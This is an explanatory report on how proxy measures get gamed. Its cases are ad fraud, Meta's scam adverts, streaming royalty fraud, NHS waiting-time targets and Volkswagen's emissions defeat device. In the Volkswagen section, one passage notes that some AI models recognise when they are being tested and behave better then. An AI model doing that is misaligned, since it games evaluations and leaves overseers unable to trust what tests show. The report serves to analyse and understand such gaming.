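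The changes in time spent on the platforms were small and varied. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. So X was apparently not maximizing the time users spent there, and could have had a less divisive feed without losing any of it. Users nevertheless reported slightly worse experiences overall, mostly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. A feed that is better for society may be one that people enjoy a little less, and a company that promises to serve its users will have to decide whether that means offering the feed they enjoy more or the one that is better for society.

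Chronological feeds are the simplest remedy. They remove the incentive to provoke replies, but also whatever useful filtering the ranking did. In the 2020 experiment, the share of political content on Facebook rose by about 15% and content from untrustworthy sources rose by about 69%, although people saw less uncivil language. Chronological feeds also rely on a proxy, recency, which accounts can game by posting more often.

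Lawmakers have mostly treated these feeds as a problem of addictive design. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act through features including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. In America, more than thirty states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had designed its products to keep children hooked. In 2024 New York and California passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and the trade group NetChoice challenged California's law on free speech grounds.

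A right to opt out of ranked feeds helps the people who use it. X offered a chronological feed in 2023, but about three quarters of the users in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were on the ranked feed, which was the default. As long as most readers stay on the ranked feed, publishers and political parties will keep writing for it. Limits on children's feeds may well do good for other reasons, but they leave companies free to choose the ranking weights for everyone else.

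## Online advertising and payment per view or play

Publishers and social media companies sell people's attention to advertisers. An advertiser wants customers but usually pays for something easier to count, such as an advert appearing on a screen. Music streaming services similarly pay by the play. Every extra view or play earns money, so anyone who can generate views without customers or plays without listeners has a reason to do so. Advertisers and honest artists lose money as a result, and scam adverts also hurt the people who believe them.

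### How automated auctions sell advertising

Ordinary websites sell much of their advertising space by automated auction. When someone opens a page, a *supply-side platform* working for the website offers the space and passes on some information about the visitor. *Demand-side platforms* working for advertisers bid for the space, and the winner's advert appears within a fraction of a second, possibly on a website the advertiser has never heard of.

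Advertisers usually pay per *impression*, meaning one display of an advert. An ordinary banner usually counts as a *viewable impression* only if at least half of it is on screen for one second. Some advertisers pay only for clicks.

Automated programs, or bots, can produce all three by loading pages and clicking on adverts. A website with real visitors can also reload its adverts every few seconds to get more impressions per visitor. An advert that stays on screen as readers scroll counts as viewable even if they ignore it, and badly placed buttons produce accidental clicks. Paying per sale would avoid most of this, but many adverts aim to influence purchases made weeks later or in a shop, and those purchases are hard to trace to a particular advert.

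### Websites made only to carry advertising

A *made-for-advertising* site draws visitors with sensational headlines and shows them as many adverts as it can. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body for companies that buy advertising, tracked $123 million of spending by 21 advertisers between September 2022 and January 2023. Its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) found that made-for-advertising sites received 21% of the impressions and 15% of the money.

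Those shares imply that an impression on one of these sites cost about a third less than one elsewhere, so the sites looked like a bargain to anyone buying on price. The investigations firm Kroll interviewed 35 people for the study, mostly from the companies between advertisers and websites. They said buyers mainly tried to get the most impressions per dollar, and agencies' performance pay often depended on how much they saved the client. One said people in the business "confuse efficiency with value". The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far too many for anyone to check by hand.

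The ANA applied the 15% to an $88 billion global market and estimated the waste at $13 billion a year. This estimate is rough because it treats every advert on these sites as worthless. It also assumes that the 21 advertisers were typical, although another 46 wanted to take part and could not get the necessary data.

The ANA (2025) reported that the share then fell to 0.39% of spending by the third quarter of 2025, half the level of the previous quarter.

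In 2023 the ANA advised advertisers to buy from approved lists, since a few hundred sites can reach most of an audience. Short approved lists don't seem to explain the fall in the made-for-advertising share, because they would have cut the number of sites per campaign much more sharply. In the second quarter of 2025, when the share was already down to about 0.8%, the ANA counted 28,958 active domains, according to StreamingMeme, a news aggregator. If that count is comparable with the earlier 44,000, campaigns had dropped only about a third of their sites.

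Blocking known offenders makes more sense given these numbers. The 2023 study used a list of 4,500 made-for-advertising sites to identify them, so an agency or auction platform could block every site on that list and still have tens of thousands of others to advertise on.

Advertisers also moved from open auctions to private ones for selected buyers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, open auctions took 59% of spending in the ANA's original study. The ANA (2025) found that private deals accounted for nearly 88% by the second quarter of 2025. This shift explains very little of the fall, because 14% of the money in private deals went to made-for-advertising sites in the 2023 study, compared with 19% in open auctions. At those rates, the shift would have reduced these sites' share of total spending from about 17% to 15%.

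Internet-connected television, which doesn't use websites, had grown to 45.6% of spending by the third quarter of 2025. That growth could roughly halve the share again, to about 8%, which is still twenty times the reported figure. Most of the fall must therefore have come from advertisers avoiding the sites, or from different advertisers taking part. Advertisers that join a benchmark like this are probably more careful than most.

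The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because the count includes only sites that someone has recognised as made for advertising. If the benchmarks still use a list of known sites, a new site isn't counted until someone adds it, and text generators have made new sites very cheap to fill.

Total waste has fallen much less. According to the ANA, only 36% of each dollar effectively reached consumers in 2023. The ANA (2026) reported a figure of 45.1% for the second quarter of 2026, although the mix of media had changed. Transaction costs took 27.2%, and another 10.1% went on adverts that did not count as viewable. Invalid traffic, which includes bots, accounted for only 0.1%, but that figure covers only what verification software detects. The 45.1% measures spending on adverts that people could have seen, whether or not those adverts sold anything.

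The ANA found that in the first quarter of 2026, the better-performing group of advertisers turned 54.0% of its spending into impressions that met the ANA's standard, compared with 32.1% for the other group.

### Scam advertising on Meta's platforms

In a scam advert, the advertiser is the one cheating. A fake investment scheme gets clicks from real people, and it can afford high bids because each victim may lose thousands of dollars. Counting clicks or checking for bots therefore does little to stop it.

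In November and December 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents, in articles reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products, would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Adverts with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, roughly 4% of revenue, and users saw an estimated 15 billion of them a day. People who clicked on one were likely to see more, because Meta chooses adverts according to users' interests.

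Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. At 95% certainty, an advertiser is 19 times as likely to be fraudulent as honest, so this threshold is right only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as keeping a fraudulent one. That ratio is hard to justify if victims' losses count, though a company that counted mainly its own lost revenue might accept it.

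Suspected fraudsters below the threshold had to pay more to win an auction. If the highest bid from an honest advertiser is $10 and Meta counts only 80% of a suspect's bid, the suspect has to bid more than $12.50 to win. Some fraudsters drop out, but Meta earns more from those that stay. Meta said that in its tests these "penalty bids" reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total advertising revenue.

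According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that this number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure.

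Stone also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This is encouraging, but user reports are themselves a proxy, and people may stop reporting if they get no response. According to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected an estimated 96% of users' valid reports of fraudsters messaging them.

Meta's staff also learned to improve a measure that regulators used. In 2024 they realised that Japanese regulators were searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of adverts, to judge how well the company tackled scams. Staff found the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted these adverts to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months the searches returned almost no such adverts, and Japan did not impose the identity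 checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

Stone replied that deleting the adverts was not misleading, because they disappeared from Meta's platforms too. The deletions protected some users. But once staff had removed scam adverts from the results of searches that regulators ran, those results were a poor guide to how many remained elsewhere.

Meta estimated that checking the identity of every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. It decided to check advertisers only where the law required it. Taiwan required these checks and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says stricter rules cut investment scam adverts by 96%, though the ministry took several other measures at the same time. In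 its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, Meta found an immediate fall in scam adverts of up to 29%. However, some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's system showed the blocked adverts more often.

In September 2026 a German court held Meta liable for fake investment adverts that used a financial portal's logo and its founder's image. The portal had reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the content, according to *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The court ruled that Meta could not use the Digital Services Act's lack-of-knowledge defence because it controls content through its algorithms and advertising practices. Meta could be fined up to €250,000 for each further fake advert, according to *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo,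 2026). Meta disagrees with the ruling and can appeal.

In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first American state to sue Meta over scam adverts (Washenko, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). The state alleges that Meta both profited from these adverts and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). An important legal question is how far Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for other people's content, covers paid adverts. Meta and the Consumer Federation of America are contesting this in another case (MediaPost, 2026, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*).

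The largest potential penalty is in Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam adverts, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million adverts in the past year, as ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reported. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. A Meta document from November 2024 had concluded that six months' revenue from its legally riskiest scam adverts, $3.5 billion, almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement, but a fine near the maximum would exceed that revenue.

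### False plays in a shared royalty pool

Music streaming services commonly set aside part of their revenue for rights holders and divide it by each one's share of all plays. A false play does not enlarge this pool, so the money paid for it comes from other rights holders' shares. If a month's pool is $1 million and a fraudster uses bots to add 10 million false plays to 200 million real ones, about $48,000 goes to the fraudster instead of the other rights holders.

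| | Without false plays | With 10 million false plays |
|---|---|---|
| Total plays | 200 million | 210 million |
| Payment per play | 0.500 cents | 0.476 cents |
| Artist with 2 million real plays | $10,000 | $9,524 |
| Fraudster | $0 | $47,619 |

In general, *f* false plays added to *h* honest ones take f/(h + f) of the pool. The artist in the example loses $476 but probably won't notice, because the number of real plays has not changed. The service pays out $1 million either way, so it has less reason to look for the fraud than an advertiser who pays for each false view does.

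If a play counts after 30 seconds, a bot account that runs for eight hours a day produces 28,800 plays in a 30-day month, so about 350 accounts can produce ten million. At $11 a month each, they cost $3,850. Avoiding detection is harder. Ten million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but spreading them across 10,000 songs might avoid this. Recording that many songs would once have cost far more than the fraud could earn, but a music generator can produce them cheaply.

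The streaming service Deezer reports in "AI music toggle lets users filter content" (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. Multiplying the highest figures suggests that fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up at most about 2.6% of all streams. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods, and it excludes fraudulent plays of human recordings, which also take money from the royalty pool. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which raises the fraudulent share of their streams by giving them fewer chances to find real listeners.

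### Cheaper content under the same payment rules

Generative AI has made songs, web pages and adverts much cheaper to produce. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested Meta's controls with adverts that promised a 10% weekly return. Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". It also suggested running them all and moving the money to whichever performed best. Horwitz declined, but a fraudster could have used this free feature to find the most persuasive version of the scam.

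Websites still earn money per impression, and uploaders still earn it per play, whether a person or an AI made the content. Detecting AI content therefore addresses only part of the problem, and it can penalise AI music that people want to hear.

A streaming service could instead divide each subscriber's fee only among the artists that the subscriber played. The 350 accounts in the example could then bring in no more than their $3,850 in subscription fees, rather than $47,619, so the fraud would lose money even if nobody detected it. Fraudsters could still profit by taking over other people's accounts, so the service would need to keep checking for false plays.

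## Hospital waiting-time targets in England

A waiting time differs from a click or a play because patients care about it directly. In the 2000s the English government set maximum waits for hospital care, published each hospital's results and put managers' jobs at risk. Some hospitals falsified records or moved delays to places the targets did not cover. But waits fell, and one target seems to have saved lives, so this case is a useful test of the claim that a measure always stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

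### "Targets and terror"

The National Health Service (NHS) provides most British health care, free to patients and funded by taxes. Someone who needs a planned operation, such as a hip replacement, first sees a family doctor, then waits to see a specialist, and then waits for admission to hospital. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) describes how the government set a maximum for that last wait. By the end of March 2001, no patient in England was to wait more than 18 months for admission. The maximum then fell by three months a year, to six months in December 2005. It reached 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a health economics research organisation.

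From 2004, a separate target required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the threshold to 95% in 2010.

From 2001 the health department also published an annual star rating for each NHS trust, the local organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets and emphasised a few key ones. Managers of poorly performing hospitals could lose their jobs, while successful hospitals got more freedom and could keep some surpluses. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this a regime of "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet production planning.

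The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Ambulance trusts had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. Within a year of this becoming a key target for their star ratings, even the worst trust reported nearly 70%. The target was old, so the reported improvement probably came from the new consequences of missing it. However, the trusts being judged supplied much of the data, so the figures could have improved without any improvement in care.

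### England compared with Scotland

England can be compared with Scotland because the UK government set health policy for both until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. The Scottish government kept a 12-month guarantee for planned treatment but did not publish each hospital's waits or threaten its managers. Propper and colleagues compared the change in English waits with the change in Scottish waits over the same years, using hospital records from 1997 to 2004 and leaving out the transition year.

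| Point in the distribution of waits | Approximate English wait in 1997–98 | Estimated effect of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4 days | +0.9 days |
| 25th percentile | 14 days | +1.1 days |
| Median | 42 days | +1.0 days (not statistically significant) |
| 75th percentile | 115 days | −11 days |
| 90th percentile | 270 days | −55 days |
| Mean | 94 days | −13 days |

Waiting times fell most for the patients who would have waited longest, as one would expect from a limit on long waits. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

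Most of the 13-day average gain comes from an increase in waits that England avoided. In the same estimates, Scottish waits after 2000 were about 12 days longer than their earlier trend implied, while English waits changed much less. The result therefore assumes that England would otherwise have followed Scotland. This assumption seems reasonable because waits in the two countries had moved similarly before the targets, and Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked the regime, later followed a similar pattern to Scotland.

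Relabelling cannot easily explain the result either. The official count covered only patients on an "active" list, and excluded any time during which a hospital had suspended a patient as unfit or unavailable. Propper and colleagues measured the whole period from the decision to admit a patient to the admission, including any suspensions. Removing patients from the list could still make waits look shorter, because someone who never has the operation has no completed wait to measure. But planned admissions also rose by 11% relative to Scotland, which hospitals could not have achieved by deleting names. There was no sign that they had treated fewer emergencies or sent planned patients home sooner to make room.

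An earlier comparison, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, although the estimates depended on which data were used.

Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with each other. They measured the pressure on a hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the limit unless treated that quarter. A hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one at the 10th, removed about 180 more from its waiting list and suspended about 70 more. That is five extra removals or suspensions for every eight extra admissions, which is a lot, although some will have been proper because patients die, get treated elsewhere or become too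 ill for surgery.

Death rates were no higher in hospitals under more pressure, and Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals either mostly reflected better list management or were too few to affect overall outcomes. This is only mildly reassuring, because a person wrongly taken off the list for a new hip is likely to stay in pain but would not affect hospital death rates. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their quality measures are crude and cover only people who were treated.

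Deaths within 30 days of admission also fell relative to Scotland, by 0.33 percentage points from an average of 1.7%. That drop seems too large for waiting-time targets alone to explain. Within England, death rates were unrelated to how much pressure hospitals were under, so other changes there probably contributed.

### The four-hour limit and deaths

There were no systematic records of emergency department waits from before the limit, so a similar comparison was not possible. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) instead used the distribution of waiting times across 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. A very large number of patients left the department just before the four-hour mark.

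The researchers counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval. They fitted a smooth curve to those who left within three hours or after more than six hours and 40 minutes, assuming the four-hour limit had not affected these patients. The curve gave an estimate of when the patients in between would have left without the limit. On this estimate, the limit shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients who would have stayed past four hours without the limit, but left before then because of it, left 59 minutes earlier on average.

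Estimating the effect on deaths is harder, because the limit changes which patients leave before four hours. Suppose 80% of the people leaving shortly before four hours would have left then anyway, and 2% of them would die within 30 days. The other 20% are sicker patients who would have stayed longer without the limit, and 4% of them would have died without it. If the limit had no effect on deaths, the death rate for the whole group would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%. If the actual rate is 2.1%, the limit has reduced deaths in this group by an eighth.

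Gruber and colleagues applied this method to the real data and found that the limit reduced deaths within 30 days by 14% among affected patients. The reduction in deaths within a year was smaller, at 3%, mainly because many more patients die within a year than within a month.

The calculation assumes that doctors did not choose healthier patients to hurry along. If they did, some of the survival attributed to the limit was not caused by it. The patients who were hurried along resembled other slow patients in characteristics such as age, which supports the assumption, but doctors know things about their patients that are not in the records.

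Further comparisons suggest that the shorter waits themselves reduced deaths. The limit shortened waits more for some levels of severity than for others, and deaths fell most at the levels where waits fell most. When hospital wards were less crowded, the limit led to more extra admissions but reduced deaths by about the same amount. In an article for VoxEU, Gruber and colleagues caution that these comparisons are not causal. Separate research on more than 5 million English patients also linked longer waits to more deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

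Staff could have created the spike at four hours by recording false times. Invented times tend to favour certain final digits, and Gruber and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that less than 1% of records were wrong. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, when the fine for a late patient was about $300 and the average payment for treating one was $140. These hospitals could have avoided the fines by falsifying a small share of their records, so their narrow misses also suggest that falsification was rare. This is good evidence for 2011–13 but weak evidence about the honesty of records in 2003.

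The limit distorted medical decisions. Doctors admitted more patients to wards, which ended their measured wait, but these patients received no significant extra treatment. Gruber and colleagues call such admissions placeholders. The extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%, so part of the cost of the shorter waits was beds for people who may not have needed them.

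### How trusts gamed the targets

Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming from inspectors, auditors, a parliamentary committee and surveys of doctors.

| Target | Method of gaming | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance within 8 minutes | Recording slightly late arrivals as on time | Inspectors found "corrected" times in a third of ambulance trusts |
| Ambulance within 8 minutes | Moving depots from the countryside to towns | Strong allegations against some trusts |
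| Four hours in the emergency department | Keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time | Inspectors' reports; the queues may have delayed help for others |
| Four hours in the emergency department | Drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations during the measurement period | Doctors reported this as widespread |
| 12 hours to reach a hospital bed | Putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds | An inspection of one trust |
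| Maximum wait for planned care | Improperly adjusting waiting lists | Auditors found nine trusts, with nearly 6,000 patient records affected |
| Family doctor within 48 hours | Refusing to book appointments further ahead | A voter's complaint to Tony Blair, then prime minister, in the 2005 election |

The worst case was an eye department that met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

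It is hard to say how common gaming was. In the investigations that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Nobody checked the data systematically. Bevan and Hood call this lack of checking the "audit hole" and note that a cynic could see it as deliberate, since ministers also wanted good figures.

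Patient surveys give some idea of how much the official figures exaggerated the improvement in emergency waiting times. Officially, the share of patients who left within four hours rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05. In surveys, the share who said they had done so rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77%. Patients' memories are imprecise and the periods do not match exactly, but patients may have noticed less than half of the official improvement.

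The regime probably did more good than harm, although there is no common scale for weighing 25 people's sight against 13 days off the average wait. The documented harms are mostly local, while the gains reached a large share of patients, and a 14% fall in deaths among those affected by the four-hour limit would outweigh a great deal of wasted money. A version with proper checks could have kept most of the benefit. Bevan and Hood recommended independent data audits, in-person inspections and some randomness in what was measured and when. Unpredictable timing would prevent hospitals from drafting in extra staff only for the week of measurement.

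### Why this proxy held up

Shorter waits were part of the goal, so a hospital that cut waits by opening another operating theatre had done what patients wanted, whatever its motive. In the first section's bonus model, the measure was well aligned with the goal, so a strong incentive did less damage. The star rating as a whole was a worse proxy. A three-star trust could contain a dreadful clinical service, and research cited by Bevan and Hood found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

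Waits are also easy to observe. Hospitals record dates and times anyway, and patients know roughly how long they waited, so the surveys could be compared with the official figures. Investors in mortgage bonds have no such check until the borrowers stop paying.

Finally, performance was poor when the regime began. When many patients wait over a year, hospitals can improve a lot through ordinary reorganisation and have less reason to cheat. Propper and colleagues suggest that staff may have worked harder because nearly everyone agreed that long waits were a problem. They also point out that the government increased funding and announced the falling limits years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise. The results hold up after adjusting for spending, but reorganising a hospital is probably easier when money is plentiful. By early 2006, with the limit at six months, over a fifth of waiting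 patients in the average hospital were at risk of breaching it within the quarter, so the easy improvements may have been running out.

### Missed targets and new league tables

The targets remained in place but did not keep waits down. By June 2024 the English NHS was missing nine of the eleven waiting-time targets in the handbook to its constitution, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024). The government has promised to restore the 18-week standard by July 2029, but the Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) asks whether progress is stalling. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judges that performance has stabilised under the Labour government, but that the government is unlikely to achieve any of its goals for the service. NHS England, the national body, celebrated better hospital figures on 12 November 2026,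 but Lister's *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand* (2026) called the improvement very small.

Published rankings of NHS trusts returned in September 2025. Mannion explains in *What a performance* that each trust now gets a quarterly place in a league table and a segment from 1 (high performing) to 4 (failing), and that those that do well gain autonomy. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* bases the overall ranking on the average of all a trust's scores.

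A league table based on average scores has more in common with the star rating than with a maximum wait. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found no consistent relationship between a hospital trust's rank on four-hour waits and its rank on 18-week waits, so the average hides large differences between departments. It may also tempt managers to work on whichever score is easiest to raise. The Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) criticises the tables for leaving out many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival. A Health Foundation analysis, summarised in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Snakes and ladders* (2026), identifies five problems in the latest results for acute hospitals and calls for a simpler and more consistent method. These criticisms concern the tables' design, and it is too early to tell from them whether the tables have made care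 better or worse.

NHS England has also paid trusts for removing patients from waiting lists after checking whether they still need treatment. These checks are useful because a list with many people who have recovered or gone elsewhere is a poor guide to demand. But trusts receive the same payment for each removal whether or not it is correct, and hospitals under pressure removed more patients in the 2000s even without such payments. Paying for completed checks instead would avoid rewarding wrong removals, and auditors could phone a random sample of the people removed.

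Seventeen of the 36 boards that buy care for their areas have set minimum waits of 12 to 16 weeks for procedures including hip, knee and cataract surgery, according to a BMJ investigation reported in *Half of ICBs delaying patient care by imposing ‘minimum waiting times’* (Dean, 2026). The boards did this because their budgets are tight, but the 18-week standard does nothing to discourage it, since a patient who waits 16 weeks from referral for a cataract operation that the hospital could have done in eight still counts as treated on time.

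## Car emissions tests and measurement on the road

Regulators have long judged cars by a short laboratory test, whereas hospital waiting times are measured during ordinary work. The result determines whether a manufacturer may sell a model and, in much of Europe, how much tax its buyers pay. The test is meant to ensure low pollution and fuel use on the road. Volkswagen passed it with software that detected when a car was being tested, while other manufacturers exploited loose rules. Regulators have since added on-road measurements, which greatly reduced one kind of gap between test results and real driving but left another.

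### A known route on rollers

In the laboratory, a driver puts the car on a *chassis dynamometer*, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill, and follows a fixed schedule of speeds and accelerations while instruments collect the exhaust. Europe's old schedule was the New European Driving Cycle. A fixed schedule makes cars comparable, but manufacturers also know in advance exactly what the car will have to do.

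The same test measures air pollutants and fuel use. Nitrogen oxides, the main problem with diesel engines, help form ozone and fine particles that damage people's health. Carbon dioxide emissions depend directly on how much fuel the car burns, so a petrol car that uses 6 litres per 100 km emits about 137 grams per kilometre.

The fuel figure mattered mainly for advertising and labels until 2007, when the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, calculate that manufacturers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had left their ranges unchanged. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to the official figure around then.

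The rules gave testers many ways to improve a car's test figure without improving the car. They could remove optional equipment to save weight, tape over the seams in the bodywork, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. These practices are gaming in the sense used here, though the rules did not expressly forbid them. The test centres were separate companies, but the manufacturers paid them, much as bond issuers pay rating agencies.

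Manufacturers could also tune an engine to run especially well at the speeds in the test. Such an engine performs equally well on a real road when driven at those speeds. A *defeat device*, by contrast, detects the test and changes how the engine or its exhaust cleaning works. The same journey then produces different emissions on rollers and on a road, so choosing better test speeds would do little to expose the device.

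### The Volkswagen software

The study that exposed Volkswagen was meant to show that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to measure diesel cars sold in America to convince European lawmakers that low nitrogen oxide emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019). It gave West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

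Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported on three diesel cars that a West Virginia University team had driven over various routes with a *portable emissions measurement system*, a set of gas analysers that travels with the car. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

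High readings on the road did not prove cheating, because the American limit for cars applied only in the laboratory. Dan Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that trip averages three or four times the laboratory result would not have been surprising. Hills, cold starts and hard acceleration could explain an increase of that size, but they could hardly explain a factor of 35.

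Volkswagen installed software in 11 million vehicles worldwide that detected test conditions and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions during the test. Emissions stayed much higher in everyday driving. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015, its engineers admitted to California's air regulator that the cars contained this defeat device, and the American authorities made the case public later that month.

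Researchers reported in 2025 that some AI models can likewise recognise when they are being tested and behave better when they do. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, but a model may learn such a habit in training without anyone intending it.

Excess diesel emissions harmed people, though the risk to any one person was small. IIASA (2017), an international research institute, reported an estimate that nitrogen oxides above the legal limits caused 1,100 American deaths in 2015. Heavy vehicles had ten times the impact of cars, so cars of all makes would account for about 100 of those deaths. The toll was probably much larger in Europe, where diesel cars were far more common.

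Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in America, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. In the bonus model from the first section, a penalty of that size greatly reduces the value of gaming. But it only deters a company that expects somebody to measure its cars outside the laboratory, and in this case a small research grant funded the measurement.

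Establishing who was personally responsible has taken much longer. In 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud, sentencing two to prison and giving the other two suspended sentences. Their appeals are pending. According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026), the court has provisionally halted the case against Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, because he is unfit to stand trial, and he denies any criminal responsibility.

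A fifth trial opened on 24 November 2026 with six defendants, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of failing to stop production and sale of the cars despite knowing about the illegal software. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre* reports that four trials are now running in parallel in Braunschweig and the court has scheduled dates for the new one until December 2028.

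### Where English law drew the line

Other carmakers deny doing what Volkswagen did. In England, about 1.6 million people have brought claims over diesel emissions. The High Court began a trial of 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën in October 2025, and Judge Sara Cockerill rejected most of the main allegations in July 2026. She ruled that a defeat device must have an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the emissions controls work differently when the system "senses the test cycle", according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

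The ruling matters because emissions controls can become less effective for reasons other than whether the car is being tested, such as the temperature of the engine or the air. A control that works fully in test conditions but less well in most real driving can leave a car just as dirty on the road, whatever its designers intended, so a legal definition based on purpose is a poor guide to how well the test predicts pollution. Manufacturers argue that a system may legitimately work differently in different conditions. The claimants' lawyers say the ruling is significantly narrower than the law applied elsewhere in Europe.

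The judge refused permission to appeal in October (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026), and the claimants intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The carmakers want more than £120 million in interim legal costs (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*). The judge did make some findings against the carmakers, including one about a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars. Mercedes has since told the court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

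### Official and real fuel consumption

The gap between official and real fuel consumption did not depend on secret software. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) tracks the gap from 2001, using fuel logs that German drivers posted on a website and, for newer cars, readings from on-board meters. The rows below, which exclude plug-in hybrids, show how far real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official value.

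| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' logs | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' logs | 37% |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' logs | 30% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' logs | 8% |
| 2023 | New | Drivers' logs | 12% |
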